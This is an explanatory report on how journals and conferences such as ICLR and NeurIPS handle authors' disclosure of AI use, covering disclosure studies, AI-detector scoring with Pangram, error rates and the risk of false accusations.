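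People whose positions depend on others' trust, such as university leaders and appointed experts, can lose them over AI use even without a misconduct ruling. Santiago Schnell resigned as provost, the chief academic officer, of Dartmouth College in the United States after a faculty investigation found undisclosed AI assistance in some of his academic writing and an opinion article. IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns* (2026) reported the resignation on 2 November. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026) describes how a professor in Sweden who had written a partly AI-generated expert opinion gave up the assignment and the fee. The national board had rejected a complaint about the opinion.

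### A statement of accountability instead of a report

Since authors rarely disclose AI use and editors can rarely check for it, some people in publishing think journals are asking the wrong question. Avi Staiman, whose company Academic Language Experts helps researchers publish in English, made this case in two articles on The Scholarly Kitchen, an academic publishing blog. In the first, he argued that authors hide AI use mainly because they fear an editor or reviewer will hold it against them. He added that they are also unsure what to report, get nothing in return for reporting it, and know that publishers seldom check. His company receives a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

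In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics*, Staiman proposes that journals replace written accounts of AI use with a short statement of accountability. Authors would tick boxes to confirm that they take full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations, that AI did not replace their judgement in analytical decisions, and that the work meets the journal's standards for reproducibility. They would also tick the kinds of task they used AI for, but only those that could affect the results, such as processing data, statistical analysis or writing code. They would not have to declare using AI to brainstorm, translate, edit or even draft the text.

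The penalties would follow the same principle. Journals would punish undisclosed AI help with writing only if there was evidence of misconduct or deception. They would publish corrections where AI had contributed to minor errors, and retract papers with fabricated data or analyses nobody could reproduce. Publishers would state that AI use is not grounds for rejection.

The proposal fits the Danish case quite well, since the board there acted on the invented passages and not on the use of the tool. Authors would also not need to remember which sentences a chatbot had written or edited. However, a reader asked about invented references, which suggested to her that the writer had not engaged with the sources. Staiman replied that they are a warning sign but can be an honest mistake, and that an AI tool had once inserted one into his own article while he was using it for formatting. Such references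 can also get into papers when AI drafts the text, which his scheme would not require authors to declare.

Staiman exempts prose on the grounds that help with writing "does not affect data or methods". That is reasonable for a drug trial, but in history or philosophy the argument is largely in the prose, so a chatbot that drafts the text may also supply some of the reasoning. Staiman's company sells language services, which gives him a commercial interest in how journals treat help with language, although this doesn't make his argument wrong.

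In *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, published on the same blog, research integrity specialists Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite course, without mentioning Staiman. They compare AI disclosure to the disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest, and attribute much of the failure to disclose AI use to inconsistent rules. They are consulting researchers worldwide on a common format, the "Vancouver Standard", and expect to refine a draft between late 2026 and early 2027. Respondents in the first round of consultation broadly agreed that a disclosure should let a specialist in the field judge whether AI might have made the work less reliable.

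Both sides want standard categories instead of free-form accounts, and both think journals should not stigmatise AI use. They disagree about whether a better form would persuade authors to fill it in. Weaver and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers had never disclosed AI use when publishing. A common standard should help if those researchers were confused, but it will help much less if they were afraid. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can reduce readers' trust and that standardisation alone won't change how people see AI.

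An accountability statement has the opposite weakness, because authors would have little reason not to sign it. Elsevier's template already includes a sentence accepting full responsibility, and authors are responsible for their articles whether or not they sign it. Tursunbayeva (2026), in *Beyond AI disclosure*, proposes a stricter form in which a named person must be able to reconstruct and defend every claim, but warns that even this could become boilerplate.

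At a panel described in Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI*, her co-author Morgan-Thomas explained that authors should not put their names to a conclusion if they cannot explain where it came from or revise it when challenged. Unlike a ticked box, that ability can be tested. An editor who doubts an author can ask how they reached a conclusion and judge the answer, without establishing which tool they used.

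## ICLR: a disclosure section in every conference paper

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main annual conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind ChatGPT. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where papers are peer reviewed like journal articles. ICLR required authors to disclose AI use in papers for its 2026 conference, and almost two-thirds of submissions included a disclosure. For 2027, it replaced the general rule with a list of tasks and made the disclosure a compulsory section of every paper.

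### The 2026 rule and its enforcement

ICLR announced the first rule in August 2025. Authors had to disclose any use of a large language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. The rule covered research ideas, code and analysis as well as writing, from grammar correction to drafting whole sections. Even if AI had produced an entire piece of research, a human author had to answer for it.

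The chairs based the disclosure requirement on the conference's existing Code of Ethics, which tells researchers to acknowledge all contributions to their work. That is an argument about credit, whereas *Nature* and COPE had argued mainly from accountability. A second rule made authors responsible for any falsehood or plagiarism a model introduced.

The Code also allows ICLR to reject papers that break it, for example by desk rejection (rejection by editors or conference chairs before peer review). In November 2025, after complaints about submissions and reviews that looked AI-written, ICLR said it would desk reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. Because this penalty applied only to extensive use, an author who hid some help with grammar broke the disclosure rule but was unlikely to be rejected for it.

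A scan with an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, had found that 9% of the papers were more than half AI text, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR also used detectors, but only to pick out papers for its area chairs to check. Area chairs are senior researchers who each oversee reviews for a batch of papers. Because detectors can be wrong, ICLR acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to nonexistent papers.

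Invented references were the easiest evidence to check. According to ICLR's March 2026 retrospective, software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It often flagged real papers, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so an area chair checked the flagged references and the program chairs, who run the conference, checked them all again. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references. ICLR desk rejected papers found to have invented references, and their authors could appeal.

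ICLR desk rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions that year, or about 4%. This total covers rejections for all causes, including threats and harassment after reviewers' names leaked. ICLR said that invented references partly explained why the rate was higher than in earlier years, but it did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected any paper simply for lacking a disclosure. An author who used AI heavily without disclosing it but checked every reference had a good chance of avoiding desk rejection.

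### What authors disclosed

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, looked for disclosures in all 19,525 submissions. They used a language model to find and classify the statements, after testing it against human readers on samples of 100. They found disclosures in 64% of the ICLR papers and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

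These rates are far above the 5.7% at BMJ Group and the 3.3% at JAMA Network, even though both publishers asked every author directly. Part of the gap arises because the 64% includes statements that the authors had used no AI. ICLR also required authors to report any use, including the light corrections that many journals exempt.

ICLR also required the disclosure to go in a separate section of the paper and threatened to penalize authors who did not disclose extensive use. EMNLP let authors disclose in either the main text or a submission checklist, which may have contributed to its lower disclosure rate. The comparison is rough because the EMNLP figure covers only accepted papers. The threat of a penalty alone cannot explain much, since BMJ's editors can also reject a manuscript for an inadequate declaration.

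The field's familiarity with AI probably matters at least as much. Machine-learning researchers build these systems and use them openly, so authors have less reason to expect reviewers to think worse of a paper for mentioning them. Once most papers contain a disclosure, disclosing AI use no longer singles anyone out. ICLR also publishes its submissions, including rejected ones, under their authors' names after reviewing ends, so colleagues can see what each author reported.

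The high rate says little about how much the disclosures told readers. Almost all of them mentioned editing, and few mentioned anything else.

| Task | Share of ICLR 2026 disclosures that mention it | Share of EMNLP 2025 disclosures that mention it | How necessary researchers think disclosure is (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% | Under 2.5 |
| Creating or editing code | 16.1% | 23.3% | 2.96 |
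| Generating synthetic data | 2.1% | 2.5% | 4.02 |
| Translating the paper | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.31 |

Only about one ICLR submission in ten disclosed AI help with programming. That seems too low for a field in which most papers depend on code and coding assistants were already common. The figure for synthetic data (artificial examples for training or testing a system) is harder to interpret. Many papers need no such data, and Mohapatra and Pruthi set their software to ignore AI use that authors described only in the methods or experiments, where a careful author might well have put it.

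Only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP disclosures stated that the authors took responsibility for the result. One such statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors say that they used a language model to refine the wording but not for the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that they take full responsibility for the content. The 95 papers did not share authors, though Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that they did. An AI detector labelled the statement as AI-written.

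The statement may be true of all 95 papers, since polishing was by far the most common use that authors reported. However, readers cannot tell from it whether the authors thought about their own case or pasted in a paragraph to satisfy the rule. The 95 copies are less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures, but a search for identical wording misses lightly reworded copies.

### Which uses researchers want to know about

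Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54. Editing for readability, finding relevant literature, formatting references and suggesting a title or structure all scored below 2.5. Authors had therefore most often reported uses that their colleagues thought had little need of disclosure, though this is partly because editing is such a common use.

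Respondents rated each task three times: once with no information about the human's part, once assuming the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely, and once assuming the AI did most of it under loose supervision. Compared with the first rating, low human involvement raised the score by 0.49 points on average, and high involvement lowered it by 0.44. The pattern held in every phase of research, but respondents disagreed widely about individual tasks.

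The 109 respondents were a small, young sample, with an average age under 27. Seventy had at most three years of research experience, and most of the 109 worked in India or the United States. Because they chose to answer a survey about AI disclosure, they may care about it more than most researchers do.

Most respondents wanted a disclosure to include the authors' acceptance of responsibility (71%) and the extent of human oversight (62%). Fewer than half wanted it to include the name of the model, which JAMA and many other journals require. The least popular item was a list of tasks for which the authors had not used AI, but about half of the ICLR disclosures included one.

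Mohapatra and Pruthi concluded that conferences should set disclosure rules task by task. They proposed that disclosure be mandatory for tasks that scored at least 3.5, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional for the rest. They also warned that disclosing AI translation may reveal to reviewers that an author is not a native speaker, even when the paper is anonymous, and suggested hiding that part of the disclosure during review.

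### The 2027 rule

ICLR adopted a disclosure rule for its 2027 conference. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists 28 tasks. Authors must disclose AI use for 12 of them, and ICLR recommends disclosing it for the other 16. The table groups most of the tasks by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Proposing or refining hypotheses | Brainstorming, finding research topics or gaps |
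| Theory | Developing models or frameworks, formulating mathematical claims, helping to prove them | None |
| Methods | Designing or commenting on methods and experiments, implementing methods | Suggesting experimental settings, creating or editing code |
| Data and results | Generating synthetic data, cleaning data, qualitative analysis, interpreting results | Transcribing recordings, making figures |
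| Literature | None | Finding and summarising earlier work, formatting references |
| Writing | Translation | Drafting parts of the paper, editing for readability, suggesting a title or structure |

The line between required and recommended disclosure matches the survey almost exactly. Seven of the eight tasks respondents rated highest are on the required list. The eighth, finding patterns in data, is on neither list, and every task respondents rated lower is on the recommended list. ICLR added eight tasks the survey did not cover, including three about mathematical claims and proofs.

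A list of tasks is clearer than a word such as "substantial", but authors still have to decide which task they were doing. A researcher who has a chatbot write the program that carries out a new method is both implementing a method, which they must disclose, and creating code, which they need not. Authors must disclose that a chatbot translated their Korean draft into English, but they are only encouraged to disclose that it rewrote every sentence of their rough English. ICLR does not require them to disclose that AI drafted parts of the paper, so the requirement mainly covers the research, and authors can choose whether to disclose most uses of AI in the writing.

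Authors disclose AI use in a separate section of the paper and give some of the same information in the submission form. ICLR's author guidelines require this "AI use statement" but only recommend statements about ethics and reproducibility. The section doesn't count towards the nine-page limit for the main text, so authors lose no space by being thorough.

ICLR also supplies a fill-in-the-blank template, nearly identical to one that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. Authors state which of the required tasks they used AI for, which they did without it, and which do not apply to their paper. They then add any recommended tasks, describe how they checked the AI's work and take responsibility for the content. An author who follows the template has to account for all 12 required tasks, including those done without AI, which the survey respondents had seen little point in listing. The author can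 therefore hide a use only by making a false statement about it.

### Disclosures in the new format

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems notice when a tool such as a web search gives them false information. Its disclosure statement comes straight after the conclusion and follows the model text almost word for word. It is set out below.

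| Part of the model text | What Yang and colleagues entered |
|---|---|
| Required tasks done with AI | Generating synthetic data, implementing methods, translation, qualitative analysis, cleaning data |
| Required tasks done without AI | Designing or commenting on methods, interpreting results |
| Required tasks that do not apply | Developing theory, three tasks to do with mathematical claims and proofs, proposing or refining hypotheses |
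| Recommended tasks done with AI | Creating and editing code, editing for readability and grammar |
| Checking | The authors reviewed all AI-assisted work, including the code and translations |
| Responsibility | The authors take responsibility for the final content |

This is much more informative than a sentence about polishing. A reader learns that AI helped make the data and the code but, according to the authors, did not interpret the results. The entry on hypotheses is less clear. Most experiments start from some expectation about the result, so "not applicable" could mean that the authors had no formal hypothesis or that they did not ask AI for one. The statement also names no model and gives no example of an error the authors caught. Those details are in the body of the paper, where Yang and colleagues name the model that wrote false values into the search results and report how often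 a second model's judgements matched those of human readers.

Authors differ most in how they describe their checks. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists 18 tasks done with AI, from proposing hypotheses to interpreting results, but its only description of the checks is "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work." The statement in *ProVe* (2026) adds that the authors tested the AI-assisted code with unit tests (small programs that check one function at a time) that they had written by hand. A reader who doubts the code could ask to see those tests.

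For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the disclosure statements in 160 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. All 160 reported using AI. In 61, AI had helped only with the text or with related tasks such as literature searches and figures. In 37 it had also helped with code, and in another 37 with the research itself, for example by suggesting ideas or interpreting results. In 24, AI had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. The remaining paper reported AI only as part of its method.

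About 60% of these authors therefore disclosed something beyond help with the text, whereas the 2026 disclosures were mostly about editing. The list of tasks may have prompted authors to report uses that they would previously have left out, but AI systems also became much better at research work in the year between, and the two effects are hard to separate. Some statements remained vague. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting commas or drafting the argument, and "data generation" leaves unclear which data AI produced.

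Leysen and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers would penalise authors for honest disclosure. They took 150 of the papers, changed only the AI-use section, and had six AI systems rate the different versions. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Three of the six systems rated the same paper significantly lower when the section stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six did so when it stated that AI had done everything. The researchers also simulated a selection process in which one of those three systems alone chose the papers. Disclosing the agent made an otherwise accepted paper 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to be rejected, beyond the rejections that a second reading would have caused anyway.

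ICLR's decisions rest on several reviews and an area chair, so one AI reviewer would have less influence there than in the simulation. The simulation still indicates that authors have most reason to understate their AI use in heavily automated work, which is the work readers would most want to know about. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could require the statement without showing it to AI reviewers.

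### What ICLR added to disclosure

A compulsory section does not guarantee that authors have read their own papers. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with apparent placeholders or unfinished results. One has tables whose captions describe all the values as "simulated placeholder results", and another has a gap in its abstract in place of the main findings. Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive, and they are a very small share of the roughly 60,000 submissions that Hiemstra (2026) reported on social media. But a signed statement that the authors had reviewed the work would not mean much for papers submitted with such obvious gaps.

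ICLR used submission limits, rather than disclosure, to control the number of weak papers. It explained that AI makes it easy to produce "paper-shaped objects" whose authors cannot check the main claims. Each researcher could submit at most 20 papers, including at most one on which no author had ever published at a major conference in the field. In 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers by members of the program committee.

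ICLR also asks reviewers for much more evidence than it asks of authors. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses AI to write or edit any part of a review must disclose it and submit both the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. The senior chairs can compare these with the final review, and a large mismatch counts as misrepresentation, as does using AI to write the first assessment. These records form an audit trail like the one Elsevier advises authors to keep, so a chair can judge whether the opinion in a polished review was the reviewer's own, which a disclosure alone could not establish.

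## NeurIPS position papers: a declaration checked by an AI detector

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), like ICLR, is a major annual machine learning conference. Since 2025 it has had a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result. NeurIPS (2026) suggested topics such as "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" and told authors to support their positions with evidence, because the track would put more emphasis on how well they argued.

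In 2026 the NeurIPS position paper track limited how much of a paper AI could write, had authors declare their AI use, and ran the submissions through an AI detector. This is the closest case in publishing to an admissions essay, because readers of both judge a person's prose and reasoning but cannot see who wrote the text.

### What authors had to declare

Authors could use AI in the research behind a position paper, but in the main text they could use it only for copy-editing and other minor changes. When they submitted, they had to state how they had used AI, if at all, and sign an attestation, a statement that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. The chairs could desk reject any paper in the track by someone who broke these commitments. The main NeurIPS program had a different AI policy, and the chairs expected authors to know which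 one applied to them.

ICLR lets authors use AI as much as they like if they disclose it, but the NeurIPS position paper track prohibited chatbot-drafted papers even if the author disclosed the AI use.

The chairs published their reasons (NeurIPS, 2026). They wrote that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, that reviewers then have to do the checking that the authors skipped, and that it becomes unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. They accepted that a careful author could verify every line and use AI only to rephrase. However, a reader cannot tell that author from a careless one, and the chairs considered "relying on author declarations" insufficient because so many papers seemed to break the rule.

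### How Pangram scored the papers

The chairs chose Pangram, a commercial AI detector, under an agreement that the company would not keep the papers. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* describes AI detection as a statistical guess based on patterns in the language, with no original to compare against. Plagiarism software, by contrast, compares a text with existing ones and can show the passage it matches.

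Developers train detectors on examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built several detectors. They had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT, then trained a classifier to separate the originals from the rewrites. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. A stricter threshold would flag fewer human texts but miss more AI ones.

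Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI writing and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. A paper of 5,000 words has about 17 windows, so if Pangram flags 14 of them, the score is 82%. A paper that scores 100% may still include human sentences, because a flagged window can contain both human and AI writing.

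Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, since Pangram had classified only 1% of the papers accepted by ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. They compared the scores with those of other papers, including some from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
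|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 came out before ChatGPT, and none of them scored 50% or higher. Scores rose steeply in both NeurIPS tracks between 2025 and 2026, but position papers had far more scores near the top. So part of the increase for position papers came from wider use of AI, and part from something particular to that track. One possible explanation is that position papers don't require experiments, which makes them easier to delegate to a chatbot.

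A long window can exaggerate AI use, because a few AI sentences may cause Pangram to flag all 300 words. The chairs therefore ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%.

The chairs also checked how much AI text the shorter windows would miss, using ten position papers they had ChatGPT write. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, seven scored at least 90% and none reached 100%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%. The chairs settled on windows of about 100 words, accepting that they would miss more AI text in order to locate it more precisely.

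### Rejections and audit trails

The chairs combined the scores with the authors' declarations and submission records. They rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal and asked authors for evidence about another 123.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them with such a score, or had another desk rejection | Desk rejection | 79 |
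| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Desk rejection unless the authors prove compliance | 123 |

For papers with middling scores, the outcome depended on the declaration. The chairs kept a paper that scored 60% in review if its authors had declared some AI help, and rejected it if its authors had not. This gives authors a reason to be open that most journals don't offer. The chairs rejected papers that scored 80% or more even if their authors had declared AI help.

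Most papers with middling scores probably came with a declaration of some AI use. With the 100-word windows, about 605 papers scored at least 50%, and the chairs acted on 301 of them. If they applied their thresholds consistently, the other 300 or so scored between 50% and 80%, and all had such a declaration. At most 22 other papers in that range had none, so more than nine in ten had one. The declarations may still have been inaccurate, since authors could have reported light editing of a paper that a chatbot had largely written.

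The 123 authors had until 15 June 2026 to provide an audit trail. They had to link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and mark three points in it:

- a version from before they used AI, containing the substance of the paper
- the version immediately after the heaviest AI editing
- the paper as submitted

Authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance, and to point to later human edits as proof that they had checked the result. The chairs would consider other evidence if the authors could justify it.

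Pangram estimates who produced the wording, whereas the audit trail shows whether the author had the ideas before using AI. An author who wrote a full draft and then had a chatbot rephrase much of it might score above 80% and still have a good case on appeal, while one who wrote every word in a program that saves no history would have had much less to show. The published policy asked authors for a statement and an attestation but did not tell them to keep drafts. Elsevier advises its authors in advance to do so.

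The chairs announced their decisions before the appeals closed. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of the appeals, so it is unclear how many of the 123 authors appealed or how many succeeded. The number of successful appeals would be useful evidence, because it would count papers with high detector scores whose authors could document their own work.

### Objections to the checks

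Several objections concern the evidence the chairs relied on. Pangram is closed software, so a rejected author cannot see why it flagged a passage. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the company also retired version 3.3.2, which NeurIPS used, on 30 September 2026. An author repeating the test now would have to use a different version and might get a different score.

The chairs' own tests used only ten 100-word passages, each from a different 2022 FAccT paper, which a language model edited, rewrote or replaced in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after edits the chairs considered permissible, and it did flag clearly forbidden uses of AI. It also never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less. These results are encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flagged one human passage in five would still make no errors on ten passages about one time in nine.

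The 159 complete FAccT papers are better evidence, but a detector that gave 1% of human-written papers a high score would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on them. The chairs reported the FAccT comparison only for the default windows, not the 100-word windows they settled on. The ideal test would use position papers known to be human-written, but no one could run it because the track began more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

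On the other hand, the chairs required very high scores. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows of 100 words, and Pangram must flag 40 of them for the paper to reach 80%. Occasional mistakes won't add up to that, so a false accusation would require Pangram to misclassify the writer's style almost everywhere in the paper.

The 22 rejections at lower scores are harder to defend. An author who used no AI and said so could have a paper rejected at a score of only 50%, without a normal appeal, while a similar author who had declared some AI help was safe up to 80%. The lower threshold therefore put people who truthfully declared no AI use at the greatest risk from a detector error. Some of the 79 rejections in the second row are weak for a different reason, because they depended partly on a co-author's other paper.

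The chairs put the burden of proof on authors. They argued that responsible and irresponsible users of AI are often indistinguishable, and that the research community should not have to do the work of making finer distinctions. They therefore expected authors who use AI heavily to keep records. This is reasonable for people who choose to use AI under a rule that restricts it, but less so for someone who used none and whom the software misjudged, since that person had no reason to document anything.

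### How often detectors are wrong

A false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels as AI-written, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it labels as human-written. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) explains why a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. A detector that labels every text as human-written produces no false positives, and it scores well for accuracy if most of the test texts are human-written.

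Nakajima and Mizuno ran the best test of the detector version NeurIPS used. They gave it 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. The share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed ranged from 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on which model had rewritten them. It missed more in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%).

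If Pangram made similar errors on whole papers, which give it much more text to judge, most of its mistakes at NeurIPS would have been AI-written papers that passed. That would protect people who wrote their own papers, but two authors who broke the rule in the same way could unfairly get different results because they had used different chatbots.

Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors show why this is hard to fix. Detectors trained only on older models caught more than 85% of the abstracts rewritten by most new models, but only 26.6% and 3.8% of those rewritten by the two new models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewritten abstracts but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of those rewritten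 by the newest model. An institution therefore has to repeat its tests on both new and older models whenever a major new model appears.

Other tests of Pangram have also found few false positives:

- A University of Chicago audit found error rates near zero on medium and long passages, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests*. Its 1,992 human texts were reviews, blog posts, news articles, novel excerpts and résumés, none of them academic argument or application essays.
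- Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, tested 278 reading responses that his students had written before ChatGPT, and Pangram labelled all of them human.
- For the newer Pangram 4, the company gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or one in 24,000 documents, as reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

Bender distrusts the company's figures. Pangram 4 produced no false positives on 25,996 student essays, and she notes that perfect results usually indicate a flaw in the test, for example that the developers had trained the system on the same essays. She also objects that the company reports false positives and false negatives in separate case studies on different texts. Her suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the false positive rate is high, and independent tests have also found it low.

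Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* states that the company's software works best on texts that are longer than a couple of hundred words, use complete sentences, cover familiar subjects and have some creative content. Formulaic and technical prose causes more errors. A 650-word college essay meets these conditions fairly well, but a technical research plan may not.

### False positives among 969 papers and 50,000 applicants

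A low error rate can still harm many people if an institution checks enough texts. If humans had written all 969 position papers, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one of them, and at 1% it would flag about ten. A university checking 50,000 human-written applications would wrongly flag 50 at the lower rate and 500 at the higher one.

How much an admissions officer should trust a flag depends on how many applicants used AI. The table is for a hypothetical 50,000 applicants with one essay each and a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays.

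| Applicants whose essay is AI-written | AI-written essays caught | Human essays flagged at 0.1% | Human essays flagged at 1% | Share of flags that are wrong (0.1% / 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 50 | 495 | 10% / 52% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 45 | 450 | 1% / 9% |
| 50% | 22,500 | 25 | 250 | 0.1% / 1% |

If hardly anyone uses AI, half of the flags from a detector with a 1% error rate are wrong. If half of the applicants use it, nearly every flag is right, but the university still wrongly suspects 250 people. It can't easily identify them, because the detector's results don't distinguish them from the applicants who did use AI.

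In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The researchers ran two detectors, GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram, on essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played any real part.

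Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of these essays as AI-written. One wrong label among five essays is enough to cast suspicion on an applicant, so the rate per applicant was higher, between 0.2% and 0.5% depending on the year. Among 50,000 applicants, that would mean 100 to 250 false accusations. GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants.

Pangram wrongly flagged far more applicants when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label, for texts it classifies as partly human and partly AI. The rate was then between 6.3% and 11.9%, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 of 50,000 applicants. A university would need this label to enforce a rule against partial AI use. The software can therefore be quite unsafe for finding essays that AI helped with, even when it is fairly safe for finding essays that AI wrote outright.

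A score like the one NeurIPS used is also coarse for short texts. A 650-word essay has only two or three windows of the default size, so its score can only be 0%, 50% or 100% with two, or 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% with three. One mistaken window out of two would put an honest applicant at the 50% threshold at which NeurIPS rejected 22 position papers. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of windows at random, about 2% of two-window essays would reach 50%, whereas a 17-window paper would need nine mistakes and would almost never reach it. Shorter windows would make the score finer, but Pangram is less reliable on less text.

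Admissions offices can decide in advance how many false accusations they are willing to accept. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the audit proposes that institutions set such a limit, for instance 0.5% of human texts, and compare detectors against it. The researchers also recommended regular retesting. With 50,000 applicants, a 0.5% limit would still allow up to 250 false accusations. The consequences also differ from the NeurIPS case, because an author can submit a rejected position paper elsewhere within weeks, while an applicant may have to wait a year.

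### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and writers with a smaller vocabulary use common words more often.

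Colleges still cite this result. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* gives it as one reason not to support using detectors, along with unreliable performance on short and mixed texts. But the detectors of 2023 are a poor guide to those of 2026. Pangram says it deliberately includes non-native English in its training data, and it reported that its test on nearly 26,000 student essays produced no false positives among English learners either.

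The independent evidence also suggests that the gap has narrowed. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants, or among those who had taken TOEFL or IELTS, a similar English test. These applicants were applying to a competitive master's program, so most of them probably wrote better English than the average TOEFL candidate. A university that admits students with weaker English would need to run its own test of the detector.

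Even an accurate detector can affect non-native writers more. International applicants to the program submitted AI-written essays considerably more often than American ones, perhaps because they had more to gain from help with their English. If a university bans AI writing and enforces the ban with a perfect detector, it will still reject a larger share of international applicants, because the disparity comes from the ban itself.

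### MIT's advice against relying on detectors

In an August 2026 report on AI in teaching, MIT (2026), a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended against relying on AI detectors. The report concerns coursework, not admissions, but it addresses the same difficulty of proving who wrote a text. The committee accepted that some detectors are reasonably accurate on text written purely by AI, but said they are unlikely to flag work in which a student has used AI to complete an outline or edit a section.

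The committee feared an arms race between detection and disguise that would waste both sides' effort. It also warned that detectors may mistake the writing of non-native speakers or neurodivergent students for AI text, and that even a low error rate makes students anxious and sets them against their teachers. The warning about non-native speakers probably overstates the problem with the best current software, but the other concerns do not depend on a high error rate.

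MIT's Committee on Discipline, which hears cases of academic misconduct, does not consider a detector's output sufficient evidence on its own. By that standard, NeurIPS would have needed further evidence to reject the 77 papers it turned down purely for scoring 90% or more on an AI detector. The comparison is imperfect because rejecting a paper does not put a misconduct finding on anyone's record.

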